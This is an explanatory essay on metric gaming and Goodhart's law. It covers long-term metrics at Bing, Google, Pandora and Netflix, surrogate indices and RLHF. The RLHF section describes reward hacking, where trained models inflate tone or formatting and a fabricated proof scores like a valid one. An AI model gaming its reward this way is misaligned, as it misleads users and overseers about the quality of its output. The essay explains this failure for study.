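# Long-term metrics and learned human preferences as remedies for metric gaming

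## What goes wrong when a system optimises a proxy, and the two remedies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Search engines, chatbots and recommender systems (the software that decides which video, post or song a person sees next) all depend on proxies. A video service may want its viewers to enjoy their evenings, but its servers record clicks and minutes watched, so its engineers tune the system to raise these numbers. This tuning is a form of optimisation, which means searching, usually automatically, for whatever makes a number larger. Often the search improves the outcome as well. When it raises the number but leaves the outcome unchanged or makes it worse, this is called proxy optimisation, or metric gaming. A ranking program that fills a page with misleading headlines because people click on them is an example of metric gaming,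 even if none of its engineers meant to mislead anyone.

Two remedies are widely used. The first scores the system on delayed outcomes, such as whether viewers come back next month, as well as immediate ones, such as whether they clicked tonight. The second drops the hand-written metric and trains a separate model to predict what human judges would approve of. Each remedy replaces one proxy with another, and how much that helps depends on why proxies fail.

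### Why systems run on proxies, and why hard selection breaks them

Some goals cannot be measured at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the true goal as a score that exists in principle but that nobody can use, perhaps because it takes too long to compute or cannot be described in terms a computer could follow. Their example is being a good scientist, for which institutions substitute citation counts. People also choose proxies for convenience, though Manheim (2023) warns in *Building less-flawed metrics* that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important".

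Other outcomes arrive too late. Online companies run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare what they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that a typical test lasts between three days and three months, while companies track the results they most want by the quarter or the year. A platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year and cannot wait a year for the results of each.

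The general warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy using measures of the money supply that had until then moved closely with incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most noticeably for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. In a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography credits the paper with the first reference to "Goodhart's law". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When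 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give some of the mathematics that the throwaway line lacked. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. Across all the options, M and G are correlated, so M looks like a good guide. If we keep only the options with the highest M, an option can be included because it is good or because its error is large and positive. The stricter the cut, the more these errors influence which options remain.

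How bad this gets depends on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large errors almost never occur, and the link between M and G within the selected group fades extremely slowly. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, the goal improves for a while and then stops improving, however high M climbs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless. The strong form, in which further optimisation does harm, occurs when the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which extremely large values turn up fairly regularly, and the goal has fewer such extremes. An extreme error can then lift any option, good or bad, above the selection threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the selected options are hardly better than options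 drawn at random, so a lower threshold would have worked better. The result can be even worse if the largest errors occur on the worst options, because a high threshold then favours those options.

In their worked figures for errors of the dangerous kind, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.9 can become counterproductive once one selects more narrowly than roughly the top half. At a correlation of 0.99 the safe limit is about the top 14%, and taking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, selection at a correlation of 0.99 is safe down to about one option in 50 billion under their rule. A high correlation in ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee that selection is safe unless one also knows something about the rare, large errors, which seldom appear in such data. A service that picks ten videos out of millions selects much more narrowly than the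 top 1%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same reasoning to training AI models, where the search runs over a model's internal settings and, under enough pressure, increasingly favours settings with large errors.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Large errors are one route to failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together.

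The regressional form is the one just described, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who drafts purely by height will probably miss the best players, because the tallest people are unlikely to also be the most skilled. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that only a perfect measure avoids this. They also model the errors as normally distributed, which is the mild case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis. In that case, the coach still does better with tall players than with random ones, and only needs to expect less of them than their height suggests.

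In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Above that point it can read too low, so people who rely on the relationship they learned in ordinary weather can underestimate a hurricane's damage. Measurements in the ordinary range may give no sign of this change. It can also be abrupt, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

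Causal failures come from acting on the measure directly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), an early version of the 2023 article, gives a classroom example. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades, so a teacher moves the weakest students to the front row. Their grades barely change, because the good grades came from motivation and attention, which a new seat doesn't provide. The teacher could have used the original seating to find strong students, but reassigning the seats broke the link between seating and grades.

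The adversarial form requires other people who respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The standard illustration is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led some people to breed cobras for the reward and left more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed", but it illustrates the problem even if it never happened. A modern example is a publisher who learns that a feed ranks posts by clicks and rewrites headlines to attract more of them.

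### A toy example with three items

Suppose a service can show a user one of three items. Item A is a misleading headline, B is a useful guide, and C is an annoying reminder that repeats until the user returns. Each item has three scores between 0 and 1: one for clicks, one for whether the user returns next week, and one for real benefit, which the service cannot observe.

| Item | Clicks | Return next week | Real benefit | Equal blend of clicks and return |
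|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Ranking by clicks alone puts A first, even though it has the least benefit. With only A and B available, the equal blend ranks B first, by 0.60 to 0.55. When the search then finds C, the blend ranks C first with 0.80, although its real benefit is a quarter of B's.

No weighting puts B first. B beats A whenever return visits carry more than about 44% of the weight, but C scores 0.80 under every weighting, because its two scores are equal, and B never scores above 0.70. A second measure helps only where its errors differ from the first's. For A, clicks overstate the benefit by 0.8 and return visits by only 0.1, so including return visits reduces the error. For C, both measures overstate the benefit by 0.6, so any weighted average of them does too.

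Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing pupils in more subjects does not stop a metric failing if the pupils cheat on every test. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an industry example similar to item C, warning of teams that notice a correlation between engagement (clicks, likes, visits and the like) at seven days and at 60 days, and then raise the seven-day figure by sending a notification every seven days. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. People used to return because they had found something worthwhile, but the notification brings them back even if they haven't.

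B could come out ahead if the service added a measure on which it is harder for C to score well. Suppose the service also asks people whether they were glad to have seen the item, and their answers match the real benefit exactly. An equal blend of all three measures then gives B 0.67, C 0.60 and A 0.40. The margin is small, however, and C would tie with B if people rated it 0.4 instead of 0.2.

### Counting delayed outcomes

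The first remedy is to measure long-term outcomes, because many ways of raising an immediate number do harm that appears later. A pushy salesperson closes more deals this month but, as Manheim notes, gets fewer repeat sales. A misleading headline gets the click before the reader finds the article disappointing. Online, the usual delayed measure is retention, which is whether users keep coming back over days, weeks or months. A company can include it in a hybrid metric, a single score that combines immediate and delayed outcomes, as the blend in the toy example did. To observe the delayed part directly, the company keeps a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months or years while everyone else moves to the new one. Where that takes too long, it can use a surrogate index to predict the late outcome from early measures.

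Tests that measure retention need to be long because retention changes slowly. According to workshop participants, a change to content ranking on a social network takes around a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users, so a one-week test would miss most of the effect.

Taking the longer view would perhaps not change decisions very often. The participants largely agreed that an effect seldom reverses its sign between the short run and the long run. The exceptions cluster in areas such as changes to how a platform judges content quality, pricing experiments, and games that squeeze players for money until they leave. One would expect clickbait to do its damage in content quality, so long-term metrics may matter most in the cases that prompted their use. There is also less evidence about how often reversals occur than the consensus suggests. Long experiments are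 costly, companies tend to end them early if the results look bad, and Sigerson and colleagues themselves describe systematic public evidence as scarce.

### Learning the measure from people

The second remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's ability to recognise a good result, which they often have even when they can't define one. No one has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but a reader shown two answers can usually say which is better. Engineers collect such judgements and use them to fit a reward model, which scores an output by how well people would probably like it. The system they want to improve is called the policy, a rule that picks an output for each input. They train the policy until its outputs earn high scores from the reward model. The appeal of RLHF is that the score can reflect qualities, such as truthfulness and tone, that never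 appear in a click log.

Human judgement also has weaknesses. Manheim, who counts it among "soft metrics", observes that programmers who rate one another's work will not reward fast but sloppy code, as a simple count of output would. But they may reward colleagues who flatter them or merely look busy.

A reward model inherits such errors and adds more, because it has to reduce many different human values to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that very different outputs can then receive the same score, so a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated one. If the judges tended to favour an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, training can increase both without improving the substance. Training can also push the policy towards kinds of output that were rare among the examples the judges saw, where the reward model's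 scores are least reliable. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law again, and RLHF is especially exposed to it because a reward model can score thousands of outputs without asking anyone, which makes very hard selection easy. An A/B test, by comparison, needs days or weeks of real users' behaviour to compare two versions.

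## Search engines: counting the delayed cost of bad results and extra adverts

A bug in an experiment once made Bing, Microsoft's search engine, show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. People who don't find an answer search again, and when the ordinary results are bad, the adverts look more relevant by comparison and attract more clicks. Bing's executives had long-term goals that included a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so both increases looked like progress. But the short-term numbers were a poor guide to those goals, because they would have favoured making the search results worse.

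### Why Bing counted sessions

Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, looked for a better measure by splitting the number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users per month isn't useful in an A/B test, because the experimenters set the size of each group.

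Queries per session is ambiguous. We can split it further into queries per task and tasks per session, where a task is whatever the person came to do. People should need fewer queries per task on a good search engine, but the number also falls when they give up. Servers also can't easily detect where one task ends and the next begins, so Bing used queries per session as a rough substitute for queries per task and considered a decrease desirable only if people were still finding what they needed.

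That left sessions per user, which became a key component of Bing's overall score for experiments. The reasoning was that satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks.

Suppose someone visits a search engine ten times a month and makes two queries each time, for a total of 20. Bad results push this up to 2.2 queries per visit, and the total rises by 10% to 22. If the person then cuts back to nine visits, the total falls to 19.8, slightly below where it started. A test that ends before the visits fall records only the increase in queries.

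However, running a test for longer does little to make measurements of sessions per user more precise. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to the ratio of the metric's coefficient of variation (its spread divided by its average) to the square root of the number of users. Longer tests include more users, which normally shrinks the margin, but the session counts of light and heavy search engine users also grow further apart, which almost cancels the benefit. Over 31 days at Bing, this ratio changed by less than 10%. Bing therefore needed more users in the test each day to detect a small change in sessions, since extra days helped only by giving delayed effects time to appear.

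### Making results worse on purpose

The bug showed that bad results could raise the wrong metrics, but not how long users take to react. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied this by deliberately giving users worse results. Their experiment enrolled 2.2 million users of a large search engine, which Sigerson and colleagues identify as Bing, and ran for 47 days in early 2011. About half got results from an older, weaker ranking program. For the query "yahoo email", it listed Yahoo's home page first, then an eHow page and a Wikipedia page, ahead of anything that looked like the page people wanted.

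On the first day, the users with worse results made 3.66 distinct queries per session, against 3.57 in the other group. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, although not by a statistically significant amount. The 30-minute rule may explain this rise, since someone who gives up and tries again an hour later is counted as having two sessions. Sessions then declined, and the drop took almost two weeks to become significant. Anyone who stopped the experiment after a few days would have seen more queries and no drop in sessions.

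Users with the worse program were active on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others, a difference of about 0.3%. Many had hardly noticed the change, because the top three results for popular queries often stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who made at least one of roughly 450 queries for which human raters had judged the new results much worse. They chose people who first made such a query after the third week, which gave them three weeks of normal behaviour to compare with. Each group had about 5,000 people.

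These people had about 5% fewer sessions in the first few days after the bad results, and as much as 20% fewer at the worst point. Their total number of queries rose for about a week, as they rephrased their searches, and then dropped below that of the comparison group. The share of navigational queries, which people use to reach a site they already have in mind, rose from 42% to 52%. There was no sign that more people abandoned the engine. One explanation that Song and colleagues consider is that people took their harder searches elsewhere, which would fit both the drop in sessions and the shift towards easier searches.

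Earlier warning signs would help when the main measure takes two weeks to move. Song and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a frequent user's weekly sessions would rise or fall. With past session counts alone, it did little better than chance. Adding clicks, session length, queries without clicks and similar measures raised its accuracy to 72%. A person's clicks seem to show dissatisfaction earlier than the number of visits does.

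### Measuring what users learn about adverts

Bad experiences can affect behaviour long after an experiment ends. Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking users after a 47-day experiment ended, and the users' sessions took about three weeks to return to normal. After another, in which a bug gave people a very bad experience, the affected groups still hadn't fully recovered three months later. Bing reused the same groups of people in new experiments, so these after-effects distorted the new results.

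In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured how adverts on Google's search pages change people's later willingness to click on adverts. They call a decline in that willingness ads blindness and an increase ads sightedness.

Suppose version B of the page shows more adverts than the usual version, A. Running A against B for several months will not isolate ads blindness, because the extra adverts change the number of clicks from the first day. This immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues could not reliably correct for this drift with a statistical model.

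Instead, they compared people who were seeing the same page but had seen different pages earlier. The simplest way was to add a post-period, in which everyone sees version A after the test. If the people who used to get B now click less than the others, their earlier experience must be the reason. The drawback is that the result comes only at the end.

To track the learning as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day they took a new random sample of cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) from a large pool that normally received A, and showed those browsers B for that day only. They compared this group with the one that had received B from the start. Both groups were being shown B, so a difference in clicking reflected what they had been shown before.

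The researchers followed ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts in this way. In each case people's willingness to click changed fastest at the beginning and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve:

learned effect after t days = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

The final effect differed between the ten changes and could be positive or negative, but a single learning rate, k, fitted all of them reasonably well. Once k is known, a company can estimate the final effect without waiting for it. If half of the learning took 30 days, for example, a 90-day test would capture seven-eighths of it, and dividing the result by 0.875 would give the final effect. The estimate is less reliable if the effect levels off later than expected. Sigerson and colleagues quote the Google researchers' observation that the learned effects for adverts on mobile phones were still growing after many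 weeks.

Even with this shortcut, each study took about three months, far too long for routine decisions. Hohnhold and colleagues used the existing studies to build a model that predicts the learned effect from measures available in a short test. The best predictor was advert quality. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes blindness and sightedness to the relevance of the adverts people had seen or clicked on, and to the quality of the pages behind them. An engine that shows its best adverts first has to fill each extra slot with a weaker one, so adding adverts tends to lower average quality and teach people to ignore adverts.

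Google could then judge a short experiment by a score that combined the revenue measured during the test with the revenue predicted after users had learned. In an invented example, if extra adverts raise revenue by 4% immediately but the model predicts that people will eventually click 6% less, long-term revenue would be 1.04 × 0.94, or about 0.98, of its original level, a loss of about 2%.

This score is still a proxy. Hohnhold and colleagues had very few examples to build it from, so they kept the model simple. It covers changes to the number and ranking of adverts but not to the page's design, which they found much harder to predict. The model was therefore not fitted to handle a design change that could raise clicks by making adverts harder to tell apart from ordinary results.

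The research changed what Google showed people. In 2011 the company altered the auction that decides which adverts appear, so that it gave more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. On smartphones, where the learned effects were strong, Google cut the number of adverts by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the result as good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figure. A cut of that size need not halve income, because the engine can drop its weakest adverts first and people may become more willing to click on those that remain.

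### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, tested the same question outside search in a much longer experiment. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analysed data from almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, varying both the breaks per hour and the adverts per break, and kept them there for 21 months. Some slots went unsold, so the group assigned the fewest adverts actually heard about 2.7 per hour and the group assigned the most heard about 5.0.

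The difference between the groups grew slowly and took 12 to 15 months to settle. In the final month, each extra advert per hour reduced total listening by about 2.1%. Goli and colleagues estimate that a one-month experiment would have found only about a third of the long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

People mostly responded by listening on fewer days. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who didn't use Pandora at all in the final month, and another 42% from people who used it on fewer days. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. Hours per active day would therefore have missed most of the loss, for much the same reason that queries per session misled Bing.

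More adverts also led some people to pay for the version without them, which then cost $4.99 a month. For each extra advert per hour, the share of people subscribing at the end of the experiment rose by 0.14 percentage points, while the share who had stopped listening rose by 0.34 points. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024) found in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* that the effect on subscriptions levelled off in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore include nearly all of the extra subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

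A company could avoid the expense of a long experiment if it could learn the same thing from its existing records. Goli and colleagues tested this by applying standard statistical methods to data from the 18 million listeners in the control group, who all had Pandora's normal settings but heard different numbers of adverts for other reasons.

| Method | Estimated change in listening per extra advert per hour |
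|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison with adjustments for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand in different cities and age groups | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods did worse. Following the same listeners over time didn't solve the problem either, as it overstated the effect on hours by about a factor of three. For subscriptions, the ordinary records gave the wrong sign, suggesting that more adverts made people less likely to pay.

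A likely cause of the error in listening hours is that advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same advert. Someone who listens all day uses up the available adverts and then hears fewer per hour. The records therefore link heavy listening with fewer adverts per hour, as though fewer adverts made people listen more, when the link arose partly because heavy listeners ran out of adverts. A company that relied on these records would have overestimated how many hours it lost to adverts and missed that adverts also lead some listeners to subscribe.

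### When dissatisfied users stay

A company that counts delayed effects takes account of annoyance only to the extent that annoyed people click less, visit less or leave. Pandora's figures suggest that this pressure can be weak. Adding one advert per hour raised the number per hour about 28% above the normal level and reduced listening by about 2%, so people would have heard roughly 25% more adverts in total. If Pandora could have sold all of them at the usual price, a firm maximising its long-term advertising revenue would have added the advert, even after counting the full delayed loss. Whether this was true in practice is not public, because the researchers' agreement with Pandora ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis.

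*Why searchers switch* describes the barrier to changing search engines as low and cites earlier work in which 70% of people who searched the web used more than one. But people may stay with whichever engine their phone or browser came with, and Google has paid billions of dollars to be that engine. Sridhar Ramaswamy, Google's former head of advertising, who later founded a rival search engine without adverts, testified in the US government's antitrust case that these payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place" (AdExchanger, *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against Google*).

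The court concluded that Google had monopoly power in general search. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* reports that the evidence included an internal study, which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted to changing its product without worrying that users might go elsewhere. In that position, even a very long experiment could show that worse results cost the company almost nothing, because users who disliked them kept coming back.

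## Netflix: predicting and weighting long-term outcomes in short experiments

Netflix members subscribe by the month and can leave if they lose interest, so the long-term outcome Netflix most wants to improve is retention. Companies call such an outcome their north star metric. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) explains that the Netflix recommender optimises for proxies for long-term retention, such as plays and thumbs (members' ratings of titles).

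Retention is hard to use in an ordinary A/B test because it changes slowly and by very little. Suppose 98% of members renew each month. A company would need about 7.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 98.02% at the usual 5% significance level. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a Netflix programme in which the median test had about 5 million.

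Netflix researchers have published work on two ways to account for retention in short experiments. One is to forecast it from what people do in the first days of a test. The other is to measure retention directly and combine the noisy result with a more precise proxy.

### How a surrogate index works

Google used a few long experiments to build a model that predicted the delayed effects of adverts. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general method that can work without earlier experiments. It needs two datasets. The older one records people's early behaviour and their long-term outcomes. The newer one comes from an experiment and records which version each person got and how they behaved early on, but their long-term outcomes aren't known yet.

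The analyst uses the old data to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures and background facts such as age. Athey and colleagues call the early measures surrogates and the prediction a surrogate index. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the treatment group's average index minus the control group's.

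If the model is a simple weighted sum, this comes down to:

forecast effect = weight 1 × effect on measure 1 + weight 2 × effect on measure 2 + …

For example, a streaming service might find from past data that each extra day of viewing in the first fortnight is associated with a 0.6-percentage-point higher chance of still subscribing after six months, and each extra title finished with a 0.2-point higher chance. If a new home page adds an average of half a day of viewing but reduces the number of titles finished by 0.5, the forecast change in six-month retention is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or +0.2 points. Without these weights, managers would have to guess whether the extra viewing made up for the drop in finished titles.

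The forecast is reliable only under three assumptions. One is that the new experiment has no confounding, which means that nothing except the version people got makes the two groups differ systematically. Random assignment satisfies this assumption.

The surrogacy assumption is harder to satisfy. It requires that, among people with the same early measures and background, the long-term outcome is unrelated to which version they got. The change must therefore affect the long-term outcome only through the early measures, which statisticians call full mediation.

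Comparability means that the same early behaviour predicts the same later outcome in the new experiment as in the old data. Athey and colleagues use adverts to show how this can fail. If the old adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product and went on to buy it. A clickbait advert also attracts clicks, but from people with no interest in buying, so a forecast of purchases based on clicks will be too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the forecast would probably reduce the error, because clickbait raises that time less than it raises clicks.

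Full mediation doesn't guarantee surrogacy, because something unrecorded may affect both early behaviour and the long-term outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing.

A model fitted to old data can overstate how much a new feature increases loyalty. Suppose a person's weekly viewing equals their free hours plus any hours the feature adds, and their loyalty score equals their viewing plus their free hours. In the old data nobody has the feature, so viewing equals free hours and loyalty is always twice viewing. A model fitted to these data will predict two points of loyalty for each hour of viewing. If the feature then adds one hour of viewing, the model will predict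 a gain of two points, but the true gain is one, because the feature doesn't give anyone more free hours.

### Forecasting nine years of job training

An analyst with only the two sets of data cannot test surrogacy or comparability, so Athey and colleagues tried the method on a programme whose long-term effect they already knew. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside County compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.2 points.

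Athey and colleagues withheld Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate them from the early ones. They fitted the index to data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. They compared its forecasts with a simple estimate that assumes the average effect so far will last all nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Simple reading (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
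|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was within 0.3 points of the true effect, while the simple reading was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. The model had nine years of records from the other counties, so it could account for how often early jobs don't last. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the direct nine-year estimate, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers.

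The success was partly due to hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. After three quarters, the forecast was still about a third too low. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, so that later researchers know how long to wait.

The full records also made it possible to test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because the employment rate over the nine years was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records and backgrounds. The forecast may still have been accurate because an error that is the same for everyone disappears when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

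Without the assumptions, we can infer very little from the early data. If we drop surrogacy, the six-quarter results are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If we keep surrogacy and drop comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

A website faces a further difficulty because a new ranking algorithm, unlike a job programme, doesn't end. It still affects what people see after the test is over, so its whole effect cannot come through their early behaviour alone. Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes among the unsolved problems of long-term forecasting.

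### When the forecast has the wrong sign

Regulators once approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with cardiac deaths. Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

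The same thing can happen on a website. Suppose that in past data each extra point of clicks predicts 0.5 points of retention. A new ranking method adds 10 points of clicks with misleading headlines, but the loss of trust lowers retention by 8 points.

forecast effect = 0.5 × 10 = +5

true effect = 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3

The company would launch the new method expecting a gain of 5 points and would lose 3 instead. Adding users to the experiment would only make the wrong estimate of +5 more precise. The company needs an early measure that reflects the loss of trust, such as how often people leave an article within seconds. A measure that captured the whole loss would give the correct forecast of −3, but one that captured only half would give 5 − 4, or +1, which still has the wrong sign.

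*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this risk. The first is whether the treatment could harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as it does here through lost trust. The second is whether something else, such as free time, could explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. The third is whether the treatment could change the surrogate for one set of people while the outcome depends on the surrogate for another.

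Bibaut and colleagues describe how the last of these could arise on a streaming service. Suppose that 90 of every 100 members would never cancel and the other 10 are wavering. A change leads the loyal members to watch two more hours a week and the wavering members to watch one hour less, and two of the wavering members cancel. Average viewing rises by 1.7 hours a week, but the service has lost 2% of its members.

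Companies may not notice when surrogacy fails. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested several methods on public data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding most of the purchases and estimating the campaign's effect from earlier signals. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical check for surrogacy failure detected the problem in just 11% of the trials. The check did detect a similar failure in an advertising dataset with 14 million users. But Chen's simulations suggest that larger samples don't solve the problem. They make smaller violations detectable, but they also narrow the confidence intervals, so violations too small to detect can still make the intervals wrong.

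Chen recommends a different method where some of the long-term outcomes have already arrived. People usually join an experiment over several weeks, so the earliest may have reached the 90-day mark when the latest have only just started. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

true effect among the early joiners + (forecast effect for everyone − forecast effect for the early joiners)

In the clickbait example, the true effect among the early joiners might be −3, while the forecast is +5.4 for them and +5.0 for everyone. The corrected estimate is −3 + (5.0 − 5.4), or −3.4. The forecast now only adjusts for chance differences between the early joiners and the rest, so it can't turn a real loss into a predicted gain of 5 points. The method is less precise than a surrogate index whose assumptions hold. It also requires the early joiners to resemble those who come later, and a company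 can't use it if it has to decide before any outcomes arrive.

### Netflix's 200 tests

Netflix has tested how often a forecast would lead to the same decision as waiting for the long-term result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 past A/B tests of the algorithms that personalise what members see. The tests compared 1,098 versions, called arms, with the existing one. For each arm, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to forecast the average effect over 63 days, then compared the forecast with the 63-day result.

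Their very simple index predicted a daily measure of behaviour from its own earlier values, with a separate weight for each of the 14 days. They fitted the weights once on the same members' behaviour before the test and once on a similar test, with much the same results.

The forecast and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion (a significant gain, a significant loss or neither) about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, 7.5 points more than the share of 63-day results, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.

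The results for launches are more informative. Zhang and colleagues assumed that Netflix would launch any version with a significant gain. Measured against the 63-day results, the forecasts had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%. (The abstract omits the word "precision", so both figures look like recall.) For every 100 versions with a significant gain at 63 days, Netflix would have launched 65 using the forecasts, along with about 17 versions without a significant gain. None of the versions chosen for launch had a significant loss at 63 days, although some could have done harm too small to detect.

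Faster testing may be worth missing a third of the good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for the missed gains, and that cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. Making up the loss this way assumes that the extra tests take few resources and that the additional ideas are as good as the original ones, which becomes less likely as a company moves down its list of ideas.

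The study provides less evidence about effects that take longer to appear. Its outcome covers only 63 days, whereas Pandora's listeners took a year or more to react fully to extra adverts. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the forecast and the result partly measure the same thing. A change that increased viewing by one minute a day for 14 days and then reduced it by 0.2 minutes a day for the remaining 49 would still raise the average, even though members were watching less by the end. The index also predicts a measure from earlier values of the same measure, so good forecasts are no evidence that the measure reflects what members value.

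Longer forecasts have sometimes done well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of promotions, forecasts of the effect on revenue over 18 months, made after the first month, were indistinguishable from the actual effect. The researchers also used the index to decide who got the promotions. Sigerson and colleagues report that this worked about as well as using the true long-term outcome, but that the comparison had too little statistical power to rule out a real difference.

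### How much weight to give the north star

Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it wants by the end of a test, but the measurement is too noisy to be conclusive. It then has to decide how much weight to give that measurement relative to a more precise measurement of something else.

Suppose a test gives two estimates of a change's effect on retention. The direct estimate compares how many people cancelled in each group, and its error has a variance of 4. The proxy estimate converts the effect on clicks into an effect on retention, and its error variance is only 1. Of this, 0.2 is sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of people, and 0.8 is structural error, which comes from clicks being an imperfect guide to retention. If the two errors are independent and average out to zero, the best blend weights each estimate by one divided by its variance:

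weight on the direct estimate = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/1) = 0.2

With ten times as many users, sampling variance falls to a tenth. The direct estimate's variance drops from 4 to 0.4, but the proxy's drops only from 1 to 0.82, because extra users don't reduce the structural error. The direct estimate's weight should then be about 0.67. With a hundred times the original number of users, it should be about 0.95.

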